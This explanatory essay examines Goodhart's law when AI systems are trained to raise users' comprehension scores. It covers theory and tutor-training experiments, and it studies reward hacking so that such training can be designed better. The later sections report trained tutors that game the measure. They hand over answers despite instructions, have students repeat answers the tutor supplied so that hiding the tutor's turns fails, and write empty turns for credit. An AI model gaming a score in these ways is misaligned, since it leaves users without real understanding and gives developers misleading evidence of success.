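# Goodhart Risk in Training AI to Maximize Measured User Comprehension

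## What it means to train an AI on user comprehension

Training an AI on user comprehension means rewarding it for how well people understand what it has told them. A developer tests users and adjusts the model based on their comprehension scores. A comprehension score is any number meant to show how well a user understood, such as a quiz result. Like other measures, comprehension scores are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with the goal once it becomes a target. The scores can rise while understanding stays the same or even falls.

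Suppose a patient with an irregular heartbeat has to decide whether to start a blood-thinning drug. An AI system explains that the drug lowers the risk of stroke and raises the risk of serious bleeding, then describes how to take it and what the alternatives are. The patient takes a ten-question quiz and gets eight right. The developer records 0.8 as the model's reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase, and repeats the process with thousands of other patients. An engineer could take the same kind of quiz before approving a software change that an AI wrote.

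### Why anyone would want this

A true statement does not inform a person who misunderstands it. Suppose an AI correctly tells a patient that a drug halves her risk of a stroke. If her risk was 2 in 100 a year and she comes away believing it was 50 in 100, she now holds a badly false belief about her own case. Asking her what she thought her risk was would reveal the mistake, which checking the AI's sentences for accuracy would miss.

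Doctors faced this gap long before AI developers did. Physicians need a patient's informed consent before an invasive procedure, and according to Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, the process should ideally ensure that the physician discloses enough and the patient understands enough. They list five components: assessing the patient's capacity to decide, discussing the relevant information, assessing comprehension, ensuring that the consent is voluntary, and documenting it with a signature. The ethical basis is autonomy, since a patient who signs without knowing what she is agreeing to has not really decided what happens to her body. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, trace the requirement that patients understand what they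 hear to a 1957 American court case and propose informed consent as a guide to how AI systems should explain themselves.

Other papers apply the consent standard to machines more directly. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) treats a person's consent as valid only if, among other conditions, her relevant beliefs are true and include the relevant facts. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, argues that a person must be able to take in information as well as have it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) adds that a patient must understand how a diagnosis was reached, which can now include the use of an autonomous AI agent.

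The analogy to consent is limited because consent requires only *sufficient* comprehension, so a physician can stop once the patient has shown it. Unless a developer builds in a stopping point, training will keep raising the comprehension score well after it has served its purpose. Menon and colleagues also warn policymakers that any rule about explanations invites bare-minimum compliance, and they advise asking for evidence. A comprehension score would be such evidence, provided it still measures comprehension after a model has been trained to raise it.

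### Who has proposed it

Explicit proposals to train AI on user comprehension are rare. Most work on honest AI defines honesty by the relation between what a system states and what it believes. A developer could apply all of the following standards without asking users any questions. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it makes only statements that it believes, and truthful if its statements are true, or almost always true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes dishonesty as stating something "believed" to be false. *Eliciting latent knowledge* poses the problem of training a model to report facts that it "knows" and its users cannot see, such as that someone has tampered with a camera. In OpenAI's *how confessions can keep language models honest*, the model follows its answer with a second output, which training rewards solely for admitting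 what the model did.

Some texts come closer to treating user comprehension as the goal. The honesty guidelines for Anthropic's model Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), rule out attempts to create false impressions in the user's mind, including through technically true statements or selective emphasis. These guidelines concern the user's beliefs, but they prohibit attempts to mislead and include no test of what the user ends up believing. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) counts clarity towards users as part of "interactive honesty". *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a critique of *Truthful AI*, goes further and argues that explicit claims matter only as a proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want) for a statement's effect on the user's brain. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*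 (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) likens a model that explains itself to a teacher who knows that success will be measured by the student's comprehension, though here the user is supposed to understand the model itself.

The most explicit proposal comes from a set of short posts that AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote in 2017. *True understanding comes from passing exams* begins with the problem that a true answer from a powerful AI may be misleading or incomprehensible. For example, the AI might truthfully say that a strategy would "reduce cancer" when the strategy works by killing everyone. Armstrong therefore proposed rewarding the AI when its human passes an exam, and most of the design consists of precautions against the human passing without understanding.

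Two AIs begin with the same beliefs, which Armstrong writes as a probability distribution P. A very large set of yes-or-no questions is prepared, each close to 50–50 given P, and the set includes the negation of every question in it. The first AI then receives new evidence, updates to P′ and talks with the human. Afterwards, one question is drawn at random. The second AI, which knows only P and learns nothing from the human, rewords the question so that a person can follow it. The human answers, and both AIs are rewarded if the answer is right. The set is too large for the human to memorise the answers, the paired negations make "always say no" useless as advice, and the second AI cannot leak the answer because it does not know it. Testing after every exchange would be tedious, so the test is given rarely and without warning; an earlier version, *Humans as a truth channel*, suggested about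 one time in a thousand.

Readers quickly found gaps. One suggested that the first AI could have the human memorise a coded string as a row of imagined objects, and the second AI could then reword a technical question as whether the third object has a warm colour. Armstrong granted that this could work if people did better with the trick than with real understanding, though he thought it brittle. In another thread on the same post, a critic objected that most differences between P and P′ may be trivial to a human, so a person could pass and still miss what matters. Armstrong accepted that this was a real issue.

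*Understanding the important facts* (Armstrong, 2017) defines a person as understanding the important facts about a situation if no short statement that would make her beliefs more accurate would also radically change her assessment of it. Because true facts can be presented in the worst possible light, the paper allows an exception when further accurate statements could undo the change. For the patient with the blood thinner, this definition is a better account of understanding than a score of eight out of ten. It is also much harder to score, since someone would have to search through everything the AI could have told her and did not.

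### Four ways to measure comprehension

Understanding cannot be observed directly, so every comprehension score is a proxy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own proposal. Four kinds of measure are common, and they record different things.

The easiest measure to collect is a self-rating, in which the patient marks how well she understood the explanation, say on a scale from 1 to 7. A self-rating needs no answer key, but it records only felt understanding, her sense of having understood, and not whether she is right.

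A recall quiz scores a user's answers against an answer key. A question such as "Which of these is a side effect of the drug?" tests whether the user can reproduce or recognise a particular statement shortly after hearing it. A ten-question quiz covers only ten of the many points that might be relevant to the user's decision, and someone has to select them.

In a teach-back, a clinician asks the patient to explain in her own words what she was told, corrects any mistakes, and repeats this until the explanation is adequate. Seely and colleagues recommend opening with a sentence such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly", which makes the clinician responsible for being clear and keeps the patient from feeling tested. They also note that the procedure has no standard definition. Clinicians use teach-back to correct misunderstandings, and it produces a comprehension score only when somebody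 grades the explanation. That score depends on the grader as well as the patient, and on which attempt is graded. Grading the final attempt can reward a model for feeding the patient its own phrases until she repeats them.

The remaining kind of measure tests what the person does with the material. A transfer question requires her to use an idea in a case she wasn't taught. For example, if the AI explained that some common medicines add to the risk of bleeding but never mentioned ibuprofen, does she think to check before taking ibuprofen for a sprained ankle? Kim and colleagues describe similar tests for people learning a concept from a chess-playing AI. They test whether the learner can recognise the concept in a new position and, where there is no answer key, whether the learner's chess rating improves. A delayed test, taken days or weeks later without the AI's help, measures how much of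 the person's understanding has lasted. A real decision comes closest to the purpose of explaining, but it is hard to grade. A patient who understood everything may still refuse the drug because she fears bleeding more than a stroke, or she may have decided based on her family's advice.

The same patient could rate her understanding at 7, get nine questions right, paraphrase the explanation fluently and still take the ibuprofen. A developer who wants many scores quickly will be drawn to the self-rating and the quiz, or will replace the patient with a simulated learner, a language model that plays the student. Kim and colleagues favour simulated learners for development work because human evaluation is expensive and hard to replicate.

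### How the score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model holds many conversations, with some randomness in what it says, and each conversation gets a score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that what it did in high-scoring conversations becomes a little more likely and what it did in low-scoring ones a little less. If eight comparable patients hear eight versions of the explanation, and four of them get 9 out of 10 while the other four get 6, the average is 7.5, so the update favours everything the model did in the conversations that ended in a 9. That could include both a helpful comparison and a remark that happened to give away question three. The update doesn't distinguish between the two, so over thousands of rounds the model learns to do both regularly.

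AI training already uses human reactions as rewards. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a form of training in which two AIs debate in front of a human judge. If the judge is 75% confident in one debater's answer, that debater gets a small positive reward and its opponent gets a small negative one. Training on user comprehension would replace the judge's confidence with the user's quiz result.

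Training searches for parameters θ that maximize the expected score E[S] over the conversations the model produces. The developer wants a high E[U], where U is how well the user understands, but U is not part of the calculation. Training therefore reliably improves understanding only if S and U continue to move together as the conversations change.

### Goodhart's law and three ways to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed his law in 1975. Central banks had targeted monetary measures that had a stable relationship to inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. The popular wording comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training a model means, by definition, making a measure the target. They therefore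 expect AI to heighten the usual risks of relying on metrics. A target can still be useful under this law, and a comprehension score may well guide training usefully for some time before it goes wrong. Such a score can go wrong in three main ways.

Teaching to the test means spending effort on what will be tested at the expense of the rest of the material. If the quiz always asks for the name of the drug, the daily dose and the most common side effect, a model can get more reward by drilling the patient on those three points than by helping them weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed. The result is score inflation, in which scores rise more than the knowledge they are supposed to measure. Armstrong saw this danger in any short exam, because the AI could have its human memorise a few meaningless answers.

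A model can also make people feel that they understand more without improving their understanding. A patient may rate her understanding higher after a smooth explanation that omits the difficult part than after one that leaves her aware of what she has not grasped. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) warns of a gradual breakdown as society pursues easily measured goals at the expense of more important ones that are harder to measure. One of its examples contrasts reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty with increasing her knowledge. The danger is greatest when the self-rating is the reward, but the same failure can occur in a teach-back if the grader mistakes fluency for understanding.

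Question steering means influencing which questions the user asks or the test contains, so that the score rises. Suppose the developer generates each quiz from the transcript of the conversation. If the model says early on that other medicines are a matter for the pharmacist, the patient may never ask about ibuprofen, so the quiz will leave it out and be easier. She may then answer all ten questions correctly, and understand each answer, without having learned whether she can take ibuprofen. Armstrong's random draw from a fixed set would prevent the model from steering the test questions, though the model could still influence what the patient asks.

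None of these failures requires an intention to deceive. Training can make some ways of talking more common simply because they score better, even if the model doesn't represent the quiz or the patient's ignorance as something to exploit. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* distinguishes systems that mislead by accident from systems whose training gives them an incentive to mislead, and a comprehension reward can create such an incentive even when its designers want only to inform. The model may tell the patient only true things that it believes, and so count as honest under the definition in *Truthful AI*. Asking the model about its methods may not help much, because models have little grasp of why they sometimes perform well, as Kim and colleagues observe.

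## Theory: why a comprehension score can rise without understanding

A model might raise a comprehension score through teaching to the test, felt understanding or question steering. Economists and AI researchers have studied the more general question of when raising a proxy stops advancing the goal behind it. Some of their results are precise enough to show how far a developer can optimize a score before further optimization stops helping.

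### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a goal and its proxy. These often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A developer who tries a thousand versions of an explanation and keeps the one whose patients score highest is selecting for good explanations but also for luck, such as correct guesses or an unusually well-read group of patients. Suppose real understanding varies between versions with a standard deviation of 10 points, luck has a standard deviation of 5, and both follow a bell curve. A version that scores 20 points above average will then, on average, be only 16 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, since the top-scoring version is still the most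 likely to be the best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to overcome, because a developer who knows how noisy the score is can adjust for it.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the score into a range where it no longer tracks understanding as it did before. Among patients who had an ordinary conversation with a doctor, those who score 9 on a quiz probably understand more than those who score 6, because nobody gave them the answers. A developer who checks the quiz against long interviews with these patients will find that the two correlate. Training then moves the model towards conversations unlike any these patients had, such as ten minutes of repeating the same ten sentences, and nobody has checked the correlation there. *Embedded Agency* adds that this variant is harder to anticipate than noise, since behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases.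 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that in AI training generally, a high reward goes with real quality at first, but the link breaks when strong optimization produces outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from.

Causal Goodhart arises when an intervention changes the relationship between the goal and the measure. Patients who understand their treatment usually remember its key phrases, and remembering the phrases helps them pass the quiz. A model that plants the phrases directly raises the score without improving understanding. Manheim and Garrabrant also consider a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which probably makes scores on two tests track each other less closely, and a teacher who simply changes the grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring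 model may learn to reward length, and training on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. The usual example is a (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A developer who rewarded improvement between a quiz early in the conversation and one at the end would risk a similar result, since a model could get a higher reward by confusing the patient before the first quiz. Manheim and Garrabrant write the cobra case as an equation that adds the regulator's measure to the agent's existing goals, and a comprehension reward does roughly the same to a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial effects aside in 2022 because its models were too weak to produce them, and cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

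*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that noise does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection about noise has some force here, because luck on a quiz makes a developer overestimate progress, while teaching to the test and question steering change what a high score means.

### Why the tail of the discrepancy matters

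Much of the formal work starts from the equation M = G + ξ, where G is the goal (how well the user understands) and M is the measure (the comprehension score). The discrepancy ξ (xi) is positive when the score overstates the user's understanding. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask what happens to G as selection for high M gets stricter, from keeping the top 10% of candidates to the top 1% to the top one in a million. The candidates could be single explanations or whole trained models. The answer depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly very large discrepancies become rare.

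If the discrepancy has a thin tail, such as that of a bell curve, large discrepancies are so rare that a very high score still partly reflects understanding. If G also follows a bell curve, stronger selection on M keeps raising G, although the correlation between M and G among the top candidates slowly shrinks towards zero. If the tail is exponential and G has a maximum, G rises and then levels off, and any further gain in the score comes entirely from the discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimization is useless but harmless. In the strong version, the tail follows a power law, so huge discrepancies are rare, but not vanishingly rare. If G has a maximum, it then rises at first, falls sharply, and ends up where it would have been without selection.

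The correlation falls because understanding has a ceiling, so an enormous score requires an enormous discrepancy, which is almost as likely for a bad explanation as for a good one. As it falls, the correlation can even turn negative. A bad explanation needs a larger discrepancy to clear a given bar, and under a power law, explanations that need a larger discrepancy overshoot the bar by more on average when they clear it. If the bar is m and the power law has exponent β, the average overshoot is (m − G)/(β − 2). With β = 3.5 and a bar of 10, this is 6.7 for an explanation that conveys nothing (G = 0) and 6 for a perfect one (G = 1).

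A high correlation between score and understanding, measured beforehand, offers little protection if the discrepancies between them follow a power law. Suppose the correlation is 0.99 across all candidates. If everything follows a bell curve, then by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb a developer could select about one candidate in fifty billion before the correlation among the top scorers disappears. With power-law discrepancies, selecting anything stricter than the top 14% may backfire, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

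Quiz scores can't exceed 100%, so they can't literally have a power-law tail, but it still matters which explanations produce the highest scores. Suppose ten of 1,000 explanations happen to give away the answers and so always produce a perfect score. If 5% of the other 990 also produce one, there are about 60 perfect scores, ten of which don't reflect understanding. Now suppose the developer makes the quiz harder without fixing the leak, so that only one in a thousand of the ordinary explanations produces a perfect score. About eleven perfect scores remain, and ten of them don't reflect understanding.

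The results so far assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which is doubtful for comprehension. A model that spends time drilling answers has less time to explain, so the score may be most inflated where understanding is poorest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, without independence, maximizing M can in the worst case drive G down without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and work through two cases.

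In one case described by Majka and El-Mhamdi, understanding and the discrepancy (the score minus understanding) both follow bell curves and may be correlated, and understanding varies more than the discrepancy. At high scores, raising the minimum score by one point raises expected understanding by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points, where a is the variance of understanding, b is the variance of the discrepancy and c is their covariance. With a = 4 and b = 1, the increase is 0.8 points when c = 0 and about 0.71 when c = 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because understanding keeps rising even as its correlation with the score weakens among the highest scores.

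In the other case, the tail is heavy and the largest discrepancies go with the lowest values of G. Expected understanding then falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where m is the bar and a higher k means a thinner tail. Doubling the bar cuts expected understanding to a quarter when k = 3 and to an eighth when k = 4. A thinner tail therefore does more harm here, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. A developer would need to know both how often large discrepancies occur and how discrepancy and understanding vary together. Neither paper measures this in a deployed system, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the study of tails in real applications to future work.

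El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a toy simulation in which an algorithm recommends content for 100 rounds, and after each round a user says whether they want more or less of some quality. The user's answers drift towards what they have already seen, and the measure underestimates that drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. Yet the algorithm that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but the simulation shows the effect arising from an ordinary-looking feedback loop.

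### Rewarding the task that someone can measure

A model from economics explains why drilling and explaining might compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their opening example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills on the exam. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating.

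In the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the measurement is exact, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured task and B₂ its value on the unmeasured one. The fraction comes from the worker's costs and amounts to how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Say that an extra minute of drilling is worth 1 and an extra minute of explaining is worth 2. If each minute of drilling displaces a quarter of a minute of explaining, the best rate is 0.5. If it displaces half a minute, the best rate is zero, and beyond that the developer would do better to penalize high scores. If drilling makes explaining *easier*, the fraction turns negative and the best rate rises above 1.

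A lot depends on whether remembering and understanding help each other or compete, and they plausibly do both. Some drilling helps, because a patient who has forgotten that her drug can cause bleeding will struggle to work out whether ibuprofen is safe for her. But repeating the fact twenty times would use up the appointment and leave no time to explain it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be optimal, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, any bonus for finishing on time is harmful because it draws all his effort away from detail. The proof assumes that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. For an AI model, the equivalent of a fixed wage would be to leave the comprehension score out of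 the reward and use it only for monitoring. Any inclination to explain things well would then have to come from the rest of the model's training.

A further result is that the employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, and attach strong incentives to the first. A developer could do this by rewarding one system for teaching the dose and the warning signs, which a patient mainly has to remember, and leaving the discussion of risks to a doctor or to a system trained differently.

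The analogy has limits because an AI model draws no wage and doesn't tire. For its tasks to compete, something else must be limited, such as the patient's attention or the length of the conversation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI alignment and describes the structure of the performance metric there as unusually transparent. A developer who can read the reward function may be able to see in advance which tasks it leaves out.

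### When announcing the questions helps

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) finds that whether keeping the questions secret is the best remedy for teaching to the test depends on how hard it is to learn and to monitor. The paper compares tests to the policing of speeding. If the police have too few cars to make speeding risky everywhere and keep their locations secret, drivers may speed everywhere. Announcing the locations at least slows traffic there.

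Suppose a course has 100 items, a test covers ten of them, and each right answer is worth 10 to the student. If the ten are secret, learning any one item has an expected value of 1. A student whose effort per item is 0.5 on the same scale will learn all 100, and a student whose effort is 2 will learn none. Once the teacher announces the ten, learning each of those is worth 10 and learning the rest is worth nothing. Both students then learn exactly ten items, which is 90 fewer than before for the first student and ten more for the second. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to students who find learning difficult.

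A comprehension reward affects patients and models differently. A tired, frightened patient resembles the slow student, and may be better off with five announced points, such as the signs of internal bleeding, than with thirty that she gives up on. Training, however, doesn't usually penalize a model for effort. Within the limits of the conversation, it reinforces whatever scores highest. A model that can anticipate the questions therefore has the quick student's incentive to narrow its teaching to them, and it doesn't need a short list to keep it from giving up. This can happen even if nobody announces the questions, as long as the same ten keep coming up in training.

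### Thirty points and thirty units of effort

Even if the test questions are kept secret, the evaluator still has to choose what kind to ask. Suppose an AI system has 30 points to convey about a treatment and 30 units of effort to spend, such as minutes of the patient's attention. Teaching a point well enough that the patient can apply it to a new case takes 3 units. Drilling the answer to a question about it takes 1. A patient who can apply a point can also answer a recall question about it, but a drilled answer doesn't help with a new transfer question. Each test has ten questions, each on a different point.

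| Test | Policy with the highest score | Average score | Usable points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten known recall questions | Drill those ten answers (10 units) | 100% | Possibly none |
| Ten secret recall questions | Drill all 30 answers (30 units) | 100% | None |
| Ten known transfer questions | Drill those ten answers (10 units) | 100% | Possibly none |
| Ten secret transfer questions | Make ten points usable (30 units) | About 33% | Ten |

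When the recall questions are known, drilling leaves 20 units that cannot raise the score. The system could use them to make six other points usable, or it could skip the drilling and use all 30 units to make the ten tested points usable. Drilling alone and both alternatives score 100%, so the reward does not favour the two better policies. Even a slight penalty for long conversations would favour drilling alone.

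If the recall questions are secret, the system has to cover all 30 points, which it can do only by drilling. A policy that teaches the patient to use ten points, which used to tie for first place, now scores about 33%. Coverage improves, because the patient leaves with thirty memorised answers instead of ten, but the reward now penalises explaining anything.

Transfer questions don't help on their own either, because a model that can anticipate them can drill the patient on the answers. Drilling stops raising the score only when the questions are both secret and new to the patient. The best policy then teaches ten points well enough for the patient to use them, and scores about 33% on average. Both features are needed because secrecy prevents narrow coverage, while transfer questions prevent shallow learning. The only test that reliably produces understanding has by far the lowest score,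 so a developer who judged the tests by how high scores rose would choose the wrong one.

Transfer questions can also fail to prevent drilling. Suppose a drilled phrase gives the patient some chance of answering a transfer question correctly, perhaps because it appears among the multiple-choice options. Drilling a point takes a third of the effort of making it usable, so once that chance exceeds one third, drilling everything is again the best policy. Drilling also wins on a secret test that mixes both kinds of question if more than a third ask for recall. The test also doesn't determine which ten points the system makes usable. If some points are easier to teach, the system will pick those, and they may not include the risk of a serious bleed. Weighting the questions by importance would help, but someone has to choose the weights.

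### What the theory leaves open

The table lists the best-scoring policies, but training may not find them. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, stress that trained models almost never satisfy their objective exactly, and they divide the shortfall into three errors. The model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, it learns from a limited sample of situations, and the search for good parameters stops short of the optimum. A tutor may therefore never learn to drill its users, or may drill only some of them. Maier and colleagues still argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization, because nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimization starts to backfire. Their argument concerns loss of control and does not estimate how soon a comprehension score would become unreliable.

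The other models also don't show how often trained AI tutors find a drilling policy, or how much understanding users lose when a tutor does. The costs of 3 and 1 are illustrative, and real costs would vary with the subject and the learner. Estimating these quantities requires experiments with tutors trained on learner scores.

Someone who accepts all of this can still argue that training on a comprehension score is better than training on user approval. Approval can also diverge from understanding, since a patient may like an answer because it is soothing. A quiz with a correct answer key at least penalizes false beliefs. The drilled patient does know ten true things about her drug, and Lazear reports the same defence of school tests, that knowing something is better than knowing nothing.

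Some formal results support using an imperfect measure gently. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy will improve on current performance, a result it calls Goldilocks' law. The theorem doesn't show that a comprehension quiz is such a proxy.

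The tail result means that a quiz could track understanding better than approval does in ordinary conversations and still be the worse target under heavy optimization, if drilling users produces a perfect score more easily than flattering them produces a perfect rating. The comprehension score is probably the better target when training is light and the quiz uses transfer questions that the model can't anticipate. That is much less clear for a fixed recall quiz under heavy training.

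## Training experiments with simulated learners

Researchers have trained several AI tutors by rewarding them for how well a learner, usually another language model, performs after talking to them. These experiments are the most direct evidence that a comprehension reward can lead tutors to teach to the test. The tutors mostly do this through answer handover, giving the learner the solution instead of helping them reach it.

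### Retesting the learner on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tutor mathematics. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose parameters stayed fixed ("frozen"). The researchers chose problems that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own, so that each one left room for help. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student tried the same problem eight more times with access to the whole conversation. Its solve rate was the share of these attempts that were correct.

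A judge model also read each conversation. It checked for answer handover and for a poor teaching manner, such as long lectures, and either accepted or rejected what it read. The reward was

r = s + (p − 1) × λ

where s is the solve rate, p is 1 if every judgement accepts the conversation and 0 otherwise, and λ (lambda) is a penalty that the researchers set. Suppose the tutor states the solution and the student then gets eight out of eight, while in another conversation the tutor only gives hints and the student gets five out of eight. With λ = 0, stating the solution earns 1 and hinting earns 0.625. With λ = 0.5, a handover that the judge catches earns only 0.5, and hinting wins.

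The results on 500 test problems followed this arithmetic fairly closely.

| Penalty λ | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations with answer handover |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained tutor | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty roughly tripled answer handover, even though the tutor was instructed never to reveal the answer. In one conversation it split an equation into cases, solved each of them and added up the results before the student had contributed anything. The size of the rise in the student's solve rate also suggests copying. The student could solve about a quarter of the problems beforehand, and a 36-point rise takes it to around 60%. That is close to the 66% the untrained tutor model solves by itself, and a student who copies can do about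 as well as the tutor.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the table as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching, but the solve rate may overstate that success. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1.5 lowers the solve rate by 15 points. Some of those points came from answers the student had just read, so losing them does not mean the student understood less. A retest on the same problem with the solution in view cannot show how many of the lost points reflected understanding.

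The penalty also reduced handover less reliably than the formula implies. Once λ exceeds 1, a handover that the judge always catches must lower the total reward, because the solve rate cannot rise by more than 1. Yet handover was still at 15.1% when λ was 1.25. The training judge may have missed some cases, and training may have stopped too early to eliminate handover. The test figures also came from a different judge model. Handover rose from 10.6% to 18.4% between λ = 0.75 and λ = 1.0, which suggests that random variation between training runs affects the results quite a lot.

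Some evidence favours keeping the score in the reward. In a stricter version, any rejected conversation received a fixed penalty whatever the student's result. A tutor trained this way raised the solve rate by 12.6 points, while one trained without the solve rate in its reward raised it by only 7.6. Rewarding the judge's approval alone therefore did not make the tutor very helpful, at least on this test.

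One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to recognise good teaching from a transcript. A student presses a calculator's square-root key instead of its square key and gets 9. The problem asks what the square key would have given. The tutor says that the original number must be 9², has the student work out 81, and announces 81 as the correct answer. It adds that it isn't giving the answer away and praises the student for working it out alone. The paper presents this as good guidance, but the correct answer is 6,561, which is 81 squared. The paper's bad example is a conversation in which another model does all the work. That criticism is fair, but the model does reach 6,561.

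### An unseen problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Two of the same researchers then changed the test. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) set three conditions meant to prevent a tutor from raising its reward simply by stating the solution.

The researchers test their student on a variant of the problem that neither the student nor the tutor saw during the conversation. If the tutor helped with the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test might ask for the same sum for 34,034. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote 8,671 such variants, changing the numbers or the story but keeping the structure of the solution. It then solved each variant again from scratch, and the researchers discarded those where the two answers differed.

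The test also replaces each of the tutor's turns in the conversation with the word "hidden", so the student can use only what it wrote itself.

Finally, a judge model reads each conversation three times and decides by majority vote whether it passes each of two gates. The correctness gate fails a tutor that makes a mathematical error or leaves a student's error uncorrected. The handover gate fails a tutor that states the final answer before the student has, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the whole path to the solution. A conversation that fails either gate scores −0.2 however much the student improved, whereas in the earlier design a large enough rise in the solve rate could outweigh a small penalty.

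A conversation that passes both gates earns the student's learning gain. The student attempts the variant 16 times before any tutoring and 16 times afterwards, and the gain compares the two shares of correct answers:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

When the student improves, the gain is the fraction of the distance to a perfect score that the student closed. Otherwise, it is after − before. A student that goes from 4 correct out of 16 to 10 has a gain of 0.5, and so does one that goes from 12 to 14. The tutor therefore gets the same reward for helping with a hard problem as with an easy one. A further factor reduces positive gains when the tutor's turns are too long.

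The tutors still found ways around the test during development. Some stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it. This put the solution in the student's own turns, so hiding the tutor's words did not remove it. Other tutors wrote turns with no content and got credit for improvement the student made unaided. Macina and colleagues found these behaviors by reading conversations and by having a separate judge estimate how much of the work the student had done. Their correctness gate now also rejects a tutor that asks the student to repeat what the tutor has just supplied.

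### Removing one condition at a time

To learn what each condition contributes, Macina and colleagues retrained a 4-billion-parameter tutor three times, leaving out one condition each time. They tested every version on 494 problems, using the unseen variant and hiding the tutor's words. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the conversations from 1 to 5 for teaching and for factual correctness. In the last two columns, a separate scoring model compares the tutor's reply with what a human teacher wrote at the same point in a recorded lesson from one of two collections, MathDial and Eedi.

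| Training | Gain on variant | Gain on tutored problem | Answer handover | Teaching | Correctness | Beats human reply, MathDial | Beats human reply, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | +0.25 | +0.37 | 31% | 3.66 | 4.19 | 78% | 72% |
| No gates | +0.23 | +0.38 | 61% | 2.80 | 3.43 | 65% | 74% |
| Tutor's words visible | +0.24 | +0.39 | 13% | 3.18 | 3.99 | 65% | 59% |
| No unseen variant | +0.23 | +0.40 | 47% | 2.72 | 3.30 | 56% | 65% |
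| No training | +0.10 | +0.11 | 17% | 2.26 | 2.88 | 30% | 39% |

The four trained versions have nearly the same learning gain on the variant, from +0.23 to +0.25, and the differences are well within the statistical uncertainty. However, they hand over the solution in anywhere from 13% to 61% of conversations. A developer who looked only at the gain would have no reason to prefer the tutor that does so in 31% of conversations to the one that does so in 61%.

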